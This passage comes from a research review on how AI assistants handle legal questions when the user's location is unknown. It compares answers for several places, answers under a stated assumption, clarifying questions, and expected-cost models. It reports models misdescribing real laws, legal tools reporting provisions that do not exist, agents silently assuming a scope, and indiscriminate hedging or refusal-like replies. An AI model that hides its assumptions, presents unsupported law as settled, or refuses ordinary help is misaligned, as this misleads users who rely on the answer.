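An error was minor if the summary was still accurate in most essential respects, and major otherwise. In one minor error, the model correctly stated that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection.

| City | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
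| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The models invented a whole law in only 0.5% of responses. Their errors were usually to misdescribe a real law or cite a section that it did not contain. When asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before the final hearing, one model cited a real section of a New South Wales Act and claimed that it let the court issue an arrest warrant. The section is about offenders who challenge the loss of their parole. A user who checked only that the Act existed would have missed the error.

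If an assistant answers for all three cities with the major-error rates in the table, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one entry has a major error is 1 − (0.76 × 0.63 × 0.54), or about 74%. The risk is 24% for a reader in Los Angeles and nearly twice that for a reader in Sydney, although the entries look equally reliable.

Errors may be even more common for smaller jurisdictions. The models cited the New South Wales tenancy Act 32 times and made an error every time. When they cited the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole of Australia, they made an error 39% of the time. Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less text about the laws of smaller places, but could not test this without access to the training data.

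The models date from late 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The difference between cities is more likely to have lasted than the rates. The test was also stricter than everyday use requires, because a user who wants to know how long a landlord can keep a deposit may not care about the subsection. The lawyers did not grade the answers themselves, though they confirmed in nearly all cases that the summary supported the answer.

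Curran and colleagues also found that the more often a model repeated the same response in the ten attempts, the less likely that response was to be wrong, with a rank correlation of −0.89. An assistant could therefore generate each entry several times before replying, then check, flag or leave out the ones that kept changing.

### Accuracy on questions that depend on the region

More recent evidence covers many more countries but is less specific to law. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) assembled over 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from school, university and professional exams, covering 91 languages and 86 countries. One category contains questions whose correct answer depends on the region, such as those about speed limits, voting ages and civil procedure. The table compares the reported accuracy of the study's four commercial models on this category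 with their accuracy on questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics.

| Model | Depends on region, original language | Depends on region, in English | Same everywhere, original language | Same everywhere, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7% | 69.7% | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 71.6% | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9% | 67.7% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
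| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.8% | 64.4% | 72.1% | 73.2% |

Although the prompt named the country each question came from, the three strongest models got about a quarter of the region-dependent questions wrong in the original language and nearly a third in English. A model can therefore get the entry for a jurisdiction wrong even when it knows the location.

The English figures matter most for a multi-jurisdiction answer, because a user who writes in English will usually get German or Brazilian law described in English. For all four models, switching to English lowered accuracy more on region-dependent questions than on the others, by 1.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Models may recall a country's rules less reliably when the question isn't in that country's language. Translation errors might also contribute, since GPT-5.5 translated the questions and people did not check all the translations.

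The scores are at best a rough guide to legal accuracy. Only about 15,000 of the questions are about law, and the region-dependent category also includes disputed historical events and differences between school curricula. The questions are also multiple choice, so a model can get about a quarter of them right by guessing among the four options, while an assistant listing the law in several jurisdictions has to write each entry without options to choose from.

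### Fifty-state surveys

Afane and colleagues came closest to testing an actual multi-jurisdiction answer, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state's unemployment insurance law contains a certain provision. The reference answers came from a 200-page comparison that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile each year. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

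Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the reference but also reported 596 that were not in it, so a reader of its survey would see many rules that do not exist. Lexis+ AI made only 97 such false reports but found just 29% of the provisions, and its survey would leave out many states.

STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had developed, scored 83%. The researchers checked the 181 provisions that STARA had apparently reported in error and found that 135 were real laws the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers didn't correct the commercial tools' scores this way, so the fair comparison is with the 83%. Even at an 8% error rate, a fifty-state survey would contain about four wrong entries on average and have less than a 2% chance of containing none.

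Human experts also leave out jurisdictions. The lawyers' official comparison listed ten states with programmes that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits, and STARA found five more. Some of STARA's mistakes came from expired rules. For example, it reported a Michigan formula that remains in the state's code but applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. An assistant that compares many jurisdictions is likely to find such rules, so it should check that each one is still in force.

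### How users rate long and cautious answers

People seem to like longer answers, at least up to a point. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 chatbot replies in late 2023. Each person rated up to four replies to the same message on a scale from 1 to 100. A reply that was one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. But the median reply was 57 words, as long as the five-place list above, so the result is weak evidence about a list of 750 words.

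The same ratings suggest that people distinguish caution from refusal. Cautious phrases made almost no difference to the score, while language that refused the request or stressed the limits of an AI lowered it by about two points per standard deviation. If this holds for legal questions, a note that the law differs elsewhere would not bother users much, but a generic answer that reads like a refusal would. The conversations were mostly about people's values, controversial topics or whatever they chose to discuss, and few probably concerned the law. People may also tolerate a warning on one reply more readily than the indiscriminate hedging that models showed in *InsufficiencyBench*.

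A long answer can be rated highly without being better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinical answers and found that the preferred ones were systematically longer but no safer. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding afterwards. Students who were already struggling may have received longer explanations, so the length may not have caused the difference. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding even after the researchers accounted for length.

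There is a little evidence about how people read long replies. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) watched people use chatbots for their own health questions. In a round with 11 participants, people who got longer answers tended to scan them for relevant information, whereas participants in an earlier round with shorter answers more often read everything. Those who got longer answers still said they valued the length and comprehensiveness. Scanning suits a list of jurisdictions, but readers may skip a condition at the end of an entry.

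Long answers also made people overlook the chatbot's questions. Only one of ten participants directly answered the clarifying questions placed in or after these answers, and some thought the questions were rhetorical. An assistant that lists five countries and then asks which one the user is in may therefore get no reply. It would do better to open with "Find your country below, or tell me if it isn't there." None of these studies asked people to find their own jurisdiction in a legal answer, so it is unknown how often they would pick the wrong entry or miss an exception.

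Assistants could leave out much of what they write in legal answers. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), experts' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. The extra words were mostly headings, background and undisputed points. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words. An assistant that needs room for more jurisdictions can cut this kind of material before it cuts exceptions.

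### When several places are useful

An answer that covers several jurisdictions works even when the user can't or won't reply. Someone asking about abortion pills can read the entry for their state without telling the company which entry they read. If the answer leaves out their state, they have to name it or look elsewhere.

Some users need the law of more than one place. A woman flying from Los Angeles to London with a stop in New York needs entries for all three cities. A student choosing between universities in Berlin and Manchester wants to compare the law in the two cities. An online seller needs the law of every place it ships to, so it faces the full risk of error given by the formula.

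Describing the law in several jurisdictions can also help people who don't know which law applies to them. The woman who lives in New Jersey and works from home for a New York company could read the rules of both states. She would then need to find out which state's law governs her job only if the rules differ on her point.

Describing the law in several places works best when the user could be in only a few. A tenant who mentions only that they live in the United Kingdom must be in England, Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland, so four entries cover every possibility. If the user gives no clue to their location, the assistant has to choose a handful of places from the whole world. It will probably choose those where most of its users live, so someone in a small country may read the whole answer without finding the law that applies to them.

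## Answering under a stated assumption

An answer that covers several places leaves the user to find the right one. If an assistant has some reason to think the user is in a particular place, it can answer for that place alone and name it, so that a user who is somewhere else has a chance to notice. For the pepper-spray question, the reply might be:

> Yes, assuming you'll carry it in California, where an adult with no felony or assault conviction may have up to 2.5 ounces of pepper spray for self-defence. Other states may set different limits, and England bans it, so I'd need to know if you'll be somewhere else.

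The reply starts with the assumed place, gives the rule there, mentions what would change elsewhere, and invites a correction. It takes 42 words, compared with 17 for a reply that assumes a place without saying so.

The place named in the assumption should be no larger than the area the rule covers. Suppose an assistant answers a question about a tenant's deposit with "Assuming you're in the UK" and then gives the English rule. A tenant in Glasgow will see nothing to correct, although Scotland has its own rental law. Stating that assumption may do more harm than stating none, because it seems to confirm that the answer applies. "Assuming you're renting in England" avoids the problem.

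An assistant can't list every place where the answer differs, so it should mention the difference that could hurt the user most. If it assumes California and says that pepper spray is legal, it should mention that some places, such as England, ban it. If it assumes England and says that the spray is illegal, it could mention that Germany and some American states allow it.

A user who doesn't correct the assumption hasn't confirmed it. If an answer begins by assuming California and the user replies "Thanks, and what about stun guns?", they may live there or may have skipped the first few words. The assistant should name the assumed place in each answer until the user says where they are.

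### A label at the start or a disclaimer at the end

An assistant could instead answer first and add a warning:

> Yes, an adult with no felony or assault conviction may carry up to 2.5 ounces for self-defence. Laws vary by location, so it's worth checking your local rules.

Both replies include a warning that the law varies, but only the first shows the user which place's law it describes. The second gives users in Los Angeles and London the same advice to check, though its answer is right for only one of them. Its closing warning would fit just as well after the German rule, so the user can't tell from it which place the assistant assumed.

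It also matters where the reply names the place. A Londoner who reads only the first sentence of the labelled reply sees "California", while one who stops after two sentences of the second reply has seen only "Yes" and a limit in ounces. The place also stays with the rule if the user copies that first sentence and sends it to a friend. Ending the reply with "This is the rule in California" would be a compromise, since it names the place, but only after the reader has taken in the answer.

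Indirect evidence suggests that people easily miss a note at the end. When Sayres and colleagues watched people use a health chatbot, the users mostly overlooked questions in or after long answers. An early label may not be enough either. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, most people failed to notice that a recommendation broke a requirement of their task, and a Londoner reading about California law faces the same sort of mismatch. Neither study tested answers that named a jurisdiction, so how many Londoners would object is uncertain. The test for American defaults by Ceron and colleagues doesn't help compare the two placements, because a reply can pass with either an early label or a note at the end.

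### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and should first try to find the missing information in context or through sources such as web search. Unless the consequences would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous, it should typically attempt an answer and tell the user what information would improve it. OpenAI adds that a trivial question may waste the user's time, and that an assumption the user can correct may work better.

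Two of OpenAI's examples show when an assistant should assume what a user means and when it should ask. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the approved reply begins with colleges in "Rochester, New York" and ends with an offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. But when a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the approved reply asks which of three teams they mean. Giving the San Francisco roster without any context is a violation, unless the assistant remembers that the user is a San Francisco fan.

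OpenAI doesn't explain why the examples differ, but "Rochester" presumably is more likely to mean the city in New York, while "the Giants" has no clearly most likely meaning. A pepper-spray question from an unknown user is more like the Giants question, because the user could be in many different places. The stakes are also higher, because a user who relies on the wrong place's law could commit an offence. OpenAI's guidance therefore seems to favour asking for the location or covering several places, unless the context points to one.

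Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI ranks no answer above a cautious wrong answer, and a cautious wrong answer above a confident one. By that ranking, a Londoner would be better off with no answer than with a vague warning and a "yes" that is true in California but not in London. An answer with a stated assumption is harder to rank, because it is accurate about California and the user can see why it might not apply to them. OpenAI also lets the assistant put a qualifier either near the uncertain part of a reply or at the end, so its guidance does not require the assistant to state its assumption at the start.

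The version with these examples is dated 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later versions. The 18 December 2025 version added principles for users under 18. The 18 August 2026 version clarified how to handle false premises, removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI doesn't mention changing the guidance on assumptions in either summary, but in both it refers to small edits that it doesn't describe.

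Stating assumptions has become more prominent in OpenAI's Model Spec since the first version was published in 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. By October 2025, the corresponding heading also included instructions to consider uncertainty and state assumptions. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants, and the company acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow it.

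OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests a stricter instruction for developers who build their own products. The model should point out that a question is ambiguous, then either ask up to three precise questions or give two or three plausible interpretations with clearly labelled assumptions. The Rochester reply would not comply, because it gives only one interpretation. A compliant reply about pepper spray might cover California, New York and England, making it a short multi-jurisdiction answer.

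In one of its published system prompts for its chatbot Claude, Anthropic tells Claude to do its best to address an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and to try to ask no more than one question per reply. This is close to OpenAI's preference for attempting an answer, but the passage doesn't require Claude to state its assumption, so Claude could comply by applying California law without saying so and then asking a question.

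*Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of Anthropic's prompts, shows the same passage in that model's prompt. *Claude Opus 4.7 Prompt Tweaks Boost Safety and Tool Use*, an unofficial summary, reports that the prompt also favours reasonable assumptions over questions and instructs Claude to try tools, including a location lookup, before turning to the user. A lookup could make the assistant's guess about the country a good one instead of a blind one. But it finds only the user's current location, so the assistant should still name the place it assumes.

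### Research agents that state their assumptions

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured how often AI systems state an assumption when a request leaves something out, and how good the resulting answers are. They studied deep research agents, which run a series of searches and write a long report with citations. Their test, UNDERSPEC-DR, works as follows:

1. Three junior researchers used one of the agents for two weeks and reworded their queries until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked.
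2. Wen and colleagues sorted the missing information into scope (such as the time, place, population or field), technical terms, and preferences about the answer. Scope was the most common, missing from 45% of the 176 first queries.
3. They had GPT-5.4 mini remove or blur these details in queries from three benchmarks, ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench. Two of the researchers checked the results and corrected some of them.
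4. Three agents, DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools, answered the complete and the reduced queries.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete query.

Removing every kind of detail from a query lowered average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Removing only the scope lowered scores significantly in seven of the nine agent-benchmark combinations. The citations didn't get significantly worse, so the agents were writing reports that were about as well sourced but answered a different question. Similarly, an assistant that assumes California law without saying so gives a Londoner accurate information about the wrong jurisdiction.

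In one example, the complete query asked about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the query didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some omissions did no damage. When a query about methotrexate, which treats eczema and other conditions, no longer specified moderate-to-severe cases, the agent covered those cases anyway and kept its perfect score. A missing location likewise affects only some legal questions, since others have the same answer everywhere.

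The researchers put each response to a reduced query in one of three classes. "Ask" means the agent asked for clarification instead of answering. "Assume" means it recognised the gap, stated an assumption and answered on that basis. "Unaware" means it answered without any sign that it had recognised the gap. GPT-5.4 mini classified the responses, and its labels agreed closely with human labels in a check of 192 responses (kappa = 0.92). The table gives the results for queries that had lost only their scope, the category that includes a missing location.

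| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.0% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.0% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 0.0% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 1.7% | 5.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.0% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 0.0% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
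| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 0.0% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 0.0% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

The agents almost never asked about a missing scope. When queries had lost all their detail, GPT-5.4 asked in 13–18% of cases, but the other two agents still asked in 2% or fewer. The agents mostly showed no sign of recognising that the scope was missing. The exceptions were two sets of DR Tulu's answers on DeepResearch Bench, where it made an explicit assumption slightly more than half the time.

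Users may have seen fewer assumptions than these figures suggest. The classification used the agents' recorded reasoning as well as their final answers, so an assumption stated only in the reasoning could count, even though someone who read just the report would not see it.

Wen and colleagues compared how much quality the answers lost in four conditions, one for each kind of missing detail and one for all of them together. In three of the four, answers with explicit assumptions lost more than answers from unaware agents. At first sight, this suggests that an assistant would do better not to state its assumptions.

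Another explanation the researchers offer is that an agent may miss a gap because it is mild and the likely meaning is easy to infer, while the gaps it notices may be ones where the user's intent is unclear. Suppose that 100 queries have mild gaps that each lower the score by 0.1 points, and another 100 have serious gaps that each lower it by 0.4, whether or not the agent states an assumption. If it states one for 10 of the mild gaps and 60 of the serious ones, its answers with assumptions lose 0.36 points on average and the rest lose 0.19, even though stating the assumption had no effect. To measure the effect of stating an assumption, researchers would have to make an agent answer the same queries with and without one.

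The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it, because the judge graded only the first answer and no user replied. A report that began "Assuming you mean bleeding in the lungs" would have scored about as badly as one that left the assumption unstated, but a surgeon could have rejected it after reading one line.

Another of the study's measurements could help developers make assumptions visible. The researchers traced where the words in each of the agents' searches came from. When the user's query lacked scope, fewer of those words came from it, and more came from outside the query, the earlier searches and the retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were filling gaps from what they had learned in training, and suggest using such words to detect missing information. The same check could work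 for legal questions. If the user never mentioned California but the assistant's first search is "California pepper spray limit", the assistant has assumed a place and should name it in the answer.

### Scoring three replies to a tenant

A long research report is a poor guide to answering a short legal question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) shows how evaluators could score replies to such a question, using the example of the tenant with broken heating who asks how many days they have to file a claim. The replies are made up, so the scores don't measure how any model behaves.

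In the default reply, the assistant gives a 30-day deadline, and in the refusal it declines to advise. In the preferred reply, it explains what the deadline depends on, offers to describe the common steps for requesting repairs, and asks where the tenant lives and when they notified the landlord.

| | Default | Refusal | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any source named exists | Pass | Pass | Pass |
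| Source is on topic | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Source supports the sentence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Claim has legal warrant | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Suitable kind of response | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A claim has legal warrant if a real and current authority supports it, applies in the relevant place, and has the legal force that the assistant attributes to it. The 30-day claim lacks warrant because it specifies no jurisdiction, and so has no statute that could support it. It passes the first two tests only because it names no source that could be fake or irrelevant, so those tests are of little use for judging a default. The refusal passes the warrant test because its only claim about the law is a general caution. It fails only on the kind of response, because the assistant could have given some safe help.

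Taranukhin and Shwartz did not include a reply that states an assumption, but another of their examples suggests how one might score. A user who has lost a federal case against a private company asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The preferred reply states the condition that no federal agency or official is a party, then gives the 30-day deadline, and it passes every test. A reply about a housing deadline that began "If you rent in" and named a state could also pass, provided the deadline was right for that state. The comparison isn't exact, because the user in the appeal example had already supplied the fact the condition depends on.

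For the last test, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a score that can reward several acts in one reply, including answering, narrowing the answer, asking and warning. Suppose the ideal reply to the tenant both narrows the answer and asks for the location. A reply that only asks has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score, which weights the two equally, is 0.67. A reply that does both scores 1. But a reply that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law scores zero whatever else it contains, so "You have 30 days. Where do you live?" would get no credit for its question.

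### Combining an answer with a question

The preferred reply to the tenant comes close to a useful combination, in which the assistant gives the part of the answer that holds everywhere and then asks for the location. It would be more useful if the assistant described a step or two right away instead of offering to:

> I suggest telling your landlord about the heating in writing and keeping a dated copy. The deadline for a claim depends on where you live. Which country and state or region are you in, and when did you first report the problem?

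A tenant who never replies can still act on the general part of the answer, but it is hard to keep local law out of that part. For example, it shouldn't include advice to stop paying rent until the heating works, because whether a tenant may do that varies from place to place. Taranukhin and Shwartz's test for whether a claim matters enough to need legal support also works here. If a member of the public might reasonably act differently because of a statement, the assistant should have legal authority for it. A specific deadline needs such authority, but a general remark that deadlines vary usually doesn't.

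Stating what applies almost everywhere and then asking for the location works better for questions about procedure than for yes-or-no questions. If a user asks "How much can I drink and still drive?", the assistant can say that driving drunk is illegal nearly everywhere and ask for the country before giving a limit. If a user asks whether pepper spray is legal, the assistant can give little general advice beyond checking the law before buying any, because even possession is a crime in England.

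When there is no useful general part but the assistant has a good guess about the location, it can give a provisional answer and follow it with a question:

> In California, you may carry up to 2.5 ounces for self-defence if you're an adult with no felony or assault conviction. Is that where you'll be carrying it?

A user in Los Angeles can leave without replying, so the question takes them almost no effort, while a user in London sees the assumed place named and then a direct question about it, which may be harder to overlook than an invitation to correct the assistant. OpenAI similarly advises that an assistant should, where feasible, start on the task while asking its question. The answer has to be short, though, because the health chatbot users who overlooked questions were reading long replies.

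If the user names a different place, the assistant should write a new answer instead of adjusting the old one. If the user replies "No, Munich", converting 2.5 ounces to grams would be useless, because legality in Germany depends on the user's age and whether the can has the official mark.

A provisional answer is less attractive when it takes a long time to produce. Wen and colleagues point out that someone who discovers a missing detail only after reading a long report has to work out what went wrong, reword the request and run the research again. The version of DR Tulu that their participants used couldn't take follow-up messages, so each correction meant starting over. Before spending several minutes comparing employment law, an agent should ask for the location, or at least show its assumption while it works so that the user can stop it.

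## Choosing a response by its expected cost

Asking for the location, listing several places and assuming one all have costs for the user, which can be compared only if they are measured on one scale. A reply's expected cost is its average cost per user. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's cost times its probability.

### From a wrong guess to a harmful answer

When an assistant silently assumes a place, the user gets the wrong law only if two things happen. The assumed place must be wrong, and the law where the user is must differ on the point they asked about. An assistant that assumes England for a user in Glasgow is wrong about the place but still right about pepper spray. So for a silent default:

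expected cost = P(place is wrong) × P(law differs, if the place is wrong) × harm of a wrong answer

The harm is also an average, because some people who read a wrong answer never act on it.

If the response states which jurisdiction it assumes or lists several, only users who don't notice that the assumption is wrong or that their jurisdiction is missing risk that harm, but reading and replying take extra time.

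### A worked example

The values below are illustrative. One unit is the inconvenience of one extra turn, so a harm of 100 is as bad as making 100 users answer a question.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumed place is wrong | 25% |
| Law differs, if the place is wrong | 60% |
| Harm of a wrong answer | 100 |
| User notices a wrong label, or that a list omits their place | 80% |
| One extra turn | 1 |
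| Reading the label | 0.2 |
| Reading the list | 2 |
| List omits the user's place | 10% |
| User leaves when asked | 10% |
| Loss when a user leaves | 10 |

The silent default is the simplest to calculate:

0.25 × 0.60 × 100 = 15

For the stated assumption, the three terms are the label, the extra turn for users who correct it, and the harm to those in the wrong place who overlook it:

0.2 + (0.25 × 0.80 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 100) = 0.2 + 0.2 + 3 = 3.4

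For the list, they are the reading time, the extra turn for users who notice that their place is missing, and the harm to those who don't and rely on another entry:

2 + (0.10 × 0.80 × 1) + (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 100) = 2 + 0.08 + 1.2 = 3.28

For asking, they are the extra turn and the loss from users who leave:

1 + (0.10 × 10) = 2

Asking therefore has the lowest expected cost in this case. The next table also shows the results if a wrong answer does much less harm, or if many more users leave when asked for their location.

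| Reply | Harm 100, 10% leave | Harm 5, 10% leave | Harm 100, 40% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent default | 15 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Stated assumption | 3.4 | 0.55 | 3.4 |
| List | 3.28 | 2.14 | 3.28 |
| Asking | 2 | 2 | 5 |

When a wrong answer does a harm of 5, stating an assumption has the lowest expected cost, and even a silent default has less than half the expected cost of asking. Asking would still have an expected cost of 1.1 if we reduced the loss for leaving from 10 to 1 because 10 seemed too high next to a harm of 5. With a harm of 100 and 40% of users leaving, the list has the lowest expected cost, but only by a tiny margin over the stated assumption. That margin would disappear if the cost of reading the list were 2.2 instead of 2.

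The values at which the ranking of the responses changes are more informative than the totals. With the other inputs unchanged, stating the assumption is better than leaving it unstated once the harm exceeds about 3, and asking is better than stating the assumption once the harm exceeds about 53. With a harm of 100, asking is no longer the best response if more than about 23% of users leave.

These calculations assume that the assistant states the law correctly once it has the right jurisdiction. Models often misstate the law even then, but those errors would add a similar amount to each option's total, so the ranking would change little.

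### The missing measurements

No study has measured these inputs for legal questions with a missing location. A company could learn from its own users how often an assumed place would be wrong and how many people leave when asked for their location. Lawyers could estimate how often the law differs for a given topic, though that would take more work. Harm is the hardest to estimate because much of it may go unreported.

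The result in the example depends heavily on the share of users who notice a wrong label, and 80% may be too high. The nearest evidence comes from the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which some recommendations broke a requirement of the task. When the researchers later explained each mistake, participants who had received the recommendation without any questions said they had noticed it in 50% of cases, compared with 40% for those who had answered clarifying questions. When they could request changes, participants had pointed out the mistake in only 38% and 30% of cases, respectively.

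Participants who suspected a problem but couldn't identify it left the faulty passage unchanged 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. The worked example should therefore use the share of users who recognise that the place is wrong and say so. If that share is 38%, the expected cost of the stated assumption rises from 3.4 to 9.6. The share would have to be about 90% for the stated assumption to match asking.

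A place name at the start of an answer is probably easier to check than a requirement buried in a smart-lock purchase, so 38% may be too low. Only a test with real legal answers could show whether it is.

### How people decide whether to ask

People face a similar choice in conversation, and Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether they weigh uncertainty against cost in this way. In one of the scenarios in their first experiment, a customer walks into a bar and asks what drinks there are. The 125 participants chose between four replies:

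- list every drink
- list only the soft drinks, for a customer who wants one
- list only the cocktails, for a customer who wants one
- ask what kind of drink the customer wants

These resemble a multi-jurisdiction answer, two stated assumptions and a clarifying question. The researchers varied whether customers were equally likely to want either kind of drink or almost certain to want one of them, and whether the menu had two or four drinks of each kind.

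When the menu was long, participants asked more often when they didn't know what the customer wanted, and tended to list only the matching drinks when the preference was fairly clear. When the menu was short, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, but they listed every drink more often when they were uncertain.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much the best available reply is likely to lose compared with the reply one would give with full information. In their model, a partial list scores 1 if it matches what the customer wants and 0 if it doesn't. A full list always scores 1 − δ, where δ is the cost of its length. If ε is the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, the best partial list has an expected regret of ε and the full list has a regret of δ. The answerer can pick whichever is better, so the expected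 regret is the smaller of the two. The probability of asking then rises with it:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

Here c is the level of regret at which a person is as likely to ask as not, and τ is how sharply the probability changes around that level. The researchers estimated all these values from the participants' choices. Putting the average estimates into the formula (τ = 3.60 and c = 0.18) gives roughly these results:

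| Situation | ε | δ | Expected regret | P(ask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long menu, preference unclear | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long menu, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short menu, preference unclear | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short menu, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

The last two rows show that uncertainty about the location matters less when there are few options, because the answerer can easily list them all instead of guessing.

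The model's predictions of how often people asked matched the data well, and versions that left out either uncertainty or the penalty for long answers fitted worse. It predicted the other replies less well. Participants who didn't know the customer's preference favoured whichever kind of drink the description had mentioned last, which the model doesn't explain.

The second experiment tested whether people's choice of action depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The researchers excluded two of the 120 participants for failing attention checks. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, where opening the wrong one does almost no harm. In a scenario with greater potential harm, a mistake would mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action,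 including asking for clarification.

A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points compared with none, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Making a potential mistake more serious raised it by only 4 or 5 points. Ratings for acting without asking fell by about 26 points with a little uncertainty and by another 8 with more, and were about 7 points lower when a mistake would be serious. People therefore considered the stakes, but gave them much less weight than whether there was any uncertainty.

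The findings suggest that people would find it natural for an assistant answering a legal question to list the rules for the four parts of the United Kingdom, but to ask which of the fifty American states they mean. It doesn't necessarily follow that an assistant should copy people's weak response to stakes, because wrongly telling someone they may carry a weapon is far worse than listing the wrong drinks. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary the downsides of asking, such as the delay or the risk of seeming incompetent, so their data can't show how people would weigh those against a mistake.

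### Getting an assistant to make the comparison

Expected regret is also the most that an answer to a question could be worth. In the worked example, the best reply that doesn't ask is the list, with an expected cost of 3.28. Knowing the location would reduce that cost to nearly zero, so the location is worth about 3.28. The assistant should therefore ask if the question costs 2, but not if it costs 5. With a harm of 5, the location is worth only 0.55.

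Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into an assistant. Before each question, a language model estimates how likely each possible user intent is, simulates the user's answers, and calculates how much they would improve the final decision. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the question. In one test, correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 point and correctly diagnosing a patient was worth 10, while a question cost the same in both. When diagnosing the patient, the assistant kept asking questions for several rounds after a method that stops at a fixed level of confidence had answered.

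Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high, scoring −0.96 at the highest penalty tested for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals, and an assistant that misjudges where its users are would make similar mistakes. The researchers chose the penalty themselves and say that measuring the real burden on users is an open problem.

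Their calculation treats the assistant's answer as final, which leaves out the main advantage of stating an assumption: the user can correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compare asking with answering and being corrected. They tested their method, REVOIR, on ambiguous general-knowledge questions with simulated users. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers, while every other method needed more.

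The same reasoning favours answering first in the legal example, if users notice a wrong label. If all of them did, stating an assumption would have an expected cost of only 0.45, which is lower than that of asking, however harmful a wrong answer was. But the simulated users knew what they had meant and could judge whether the answer addressed it, whereas a Londoner who misses the word "California" has no reason to object.

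A developer also can't count on a model to make this comparison unprompted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models without REVOIR asked very few questions when set to reason for longer, and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer.

Scoring methods can also leave out the inputs that matter most. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score a whole conversation as follows:

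score = 1 if the assistant identifies what the user meant, otherwise 0, minus a cost for the length of its messages and penalties for unhelpful questions

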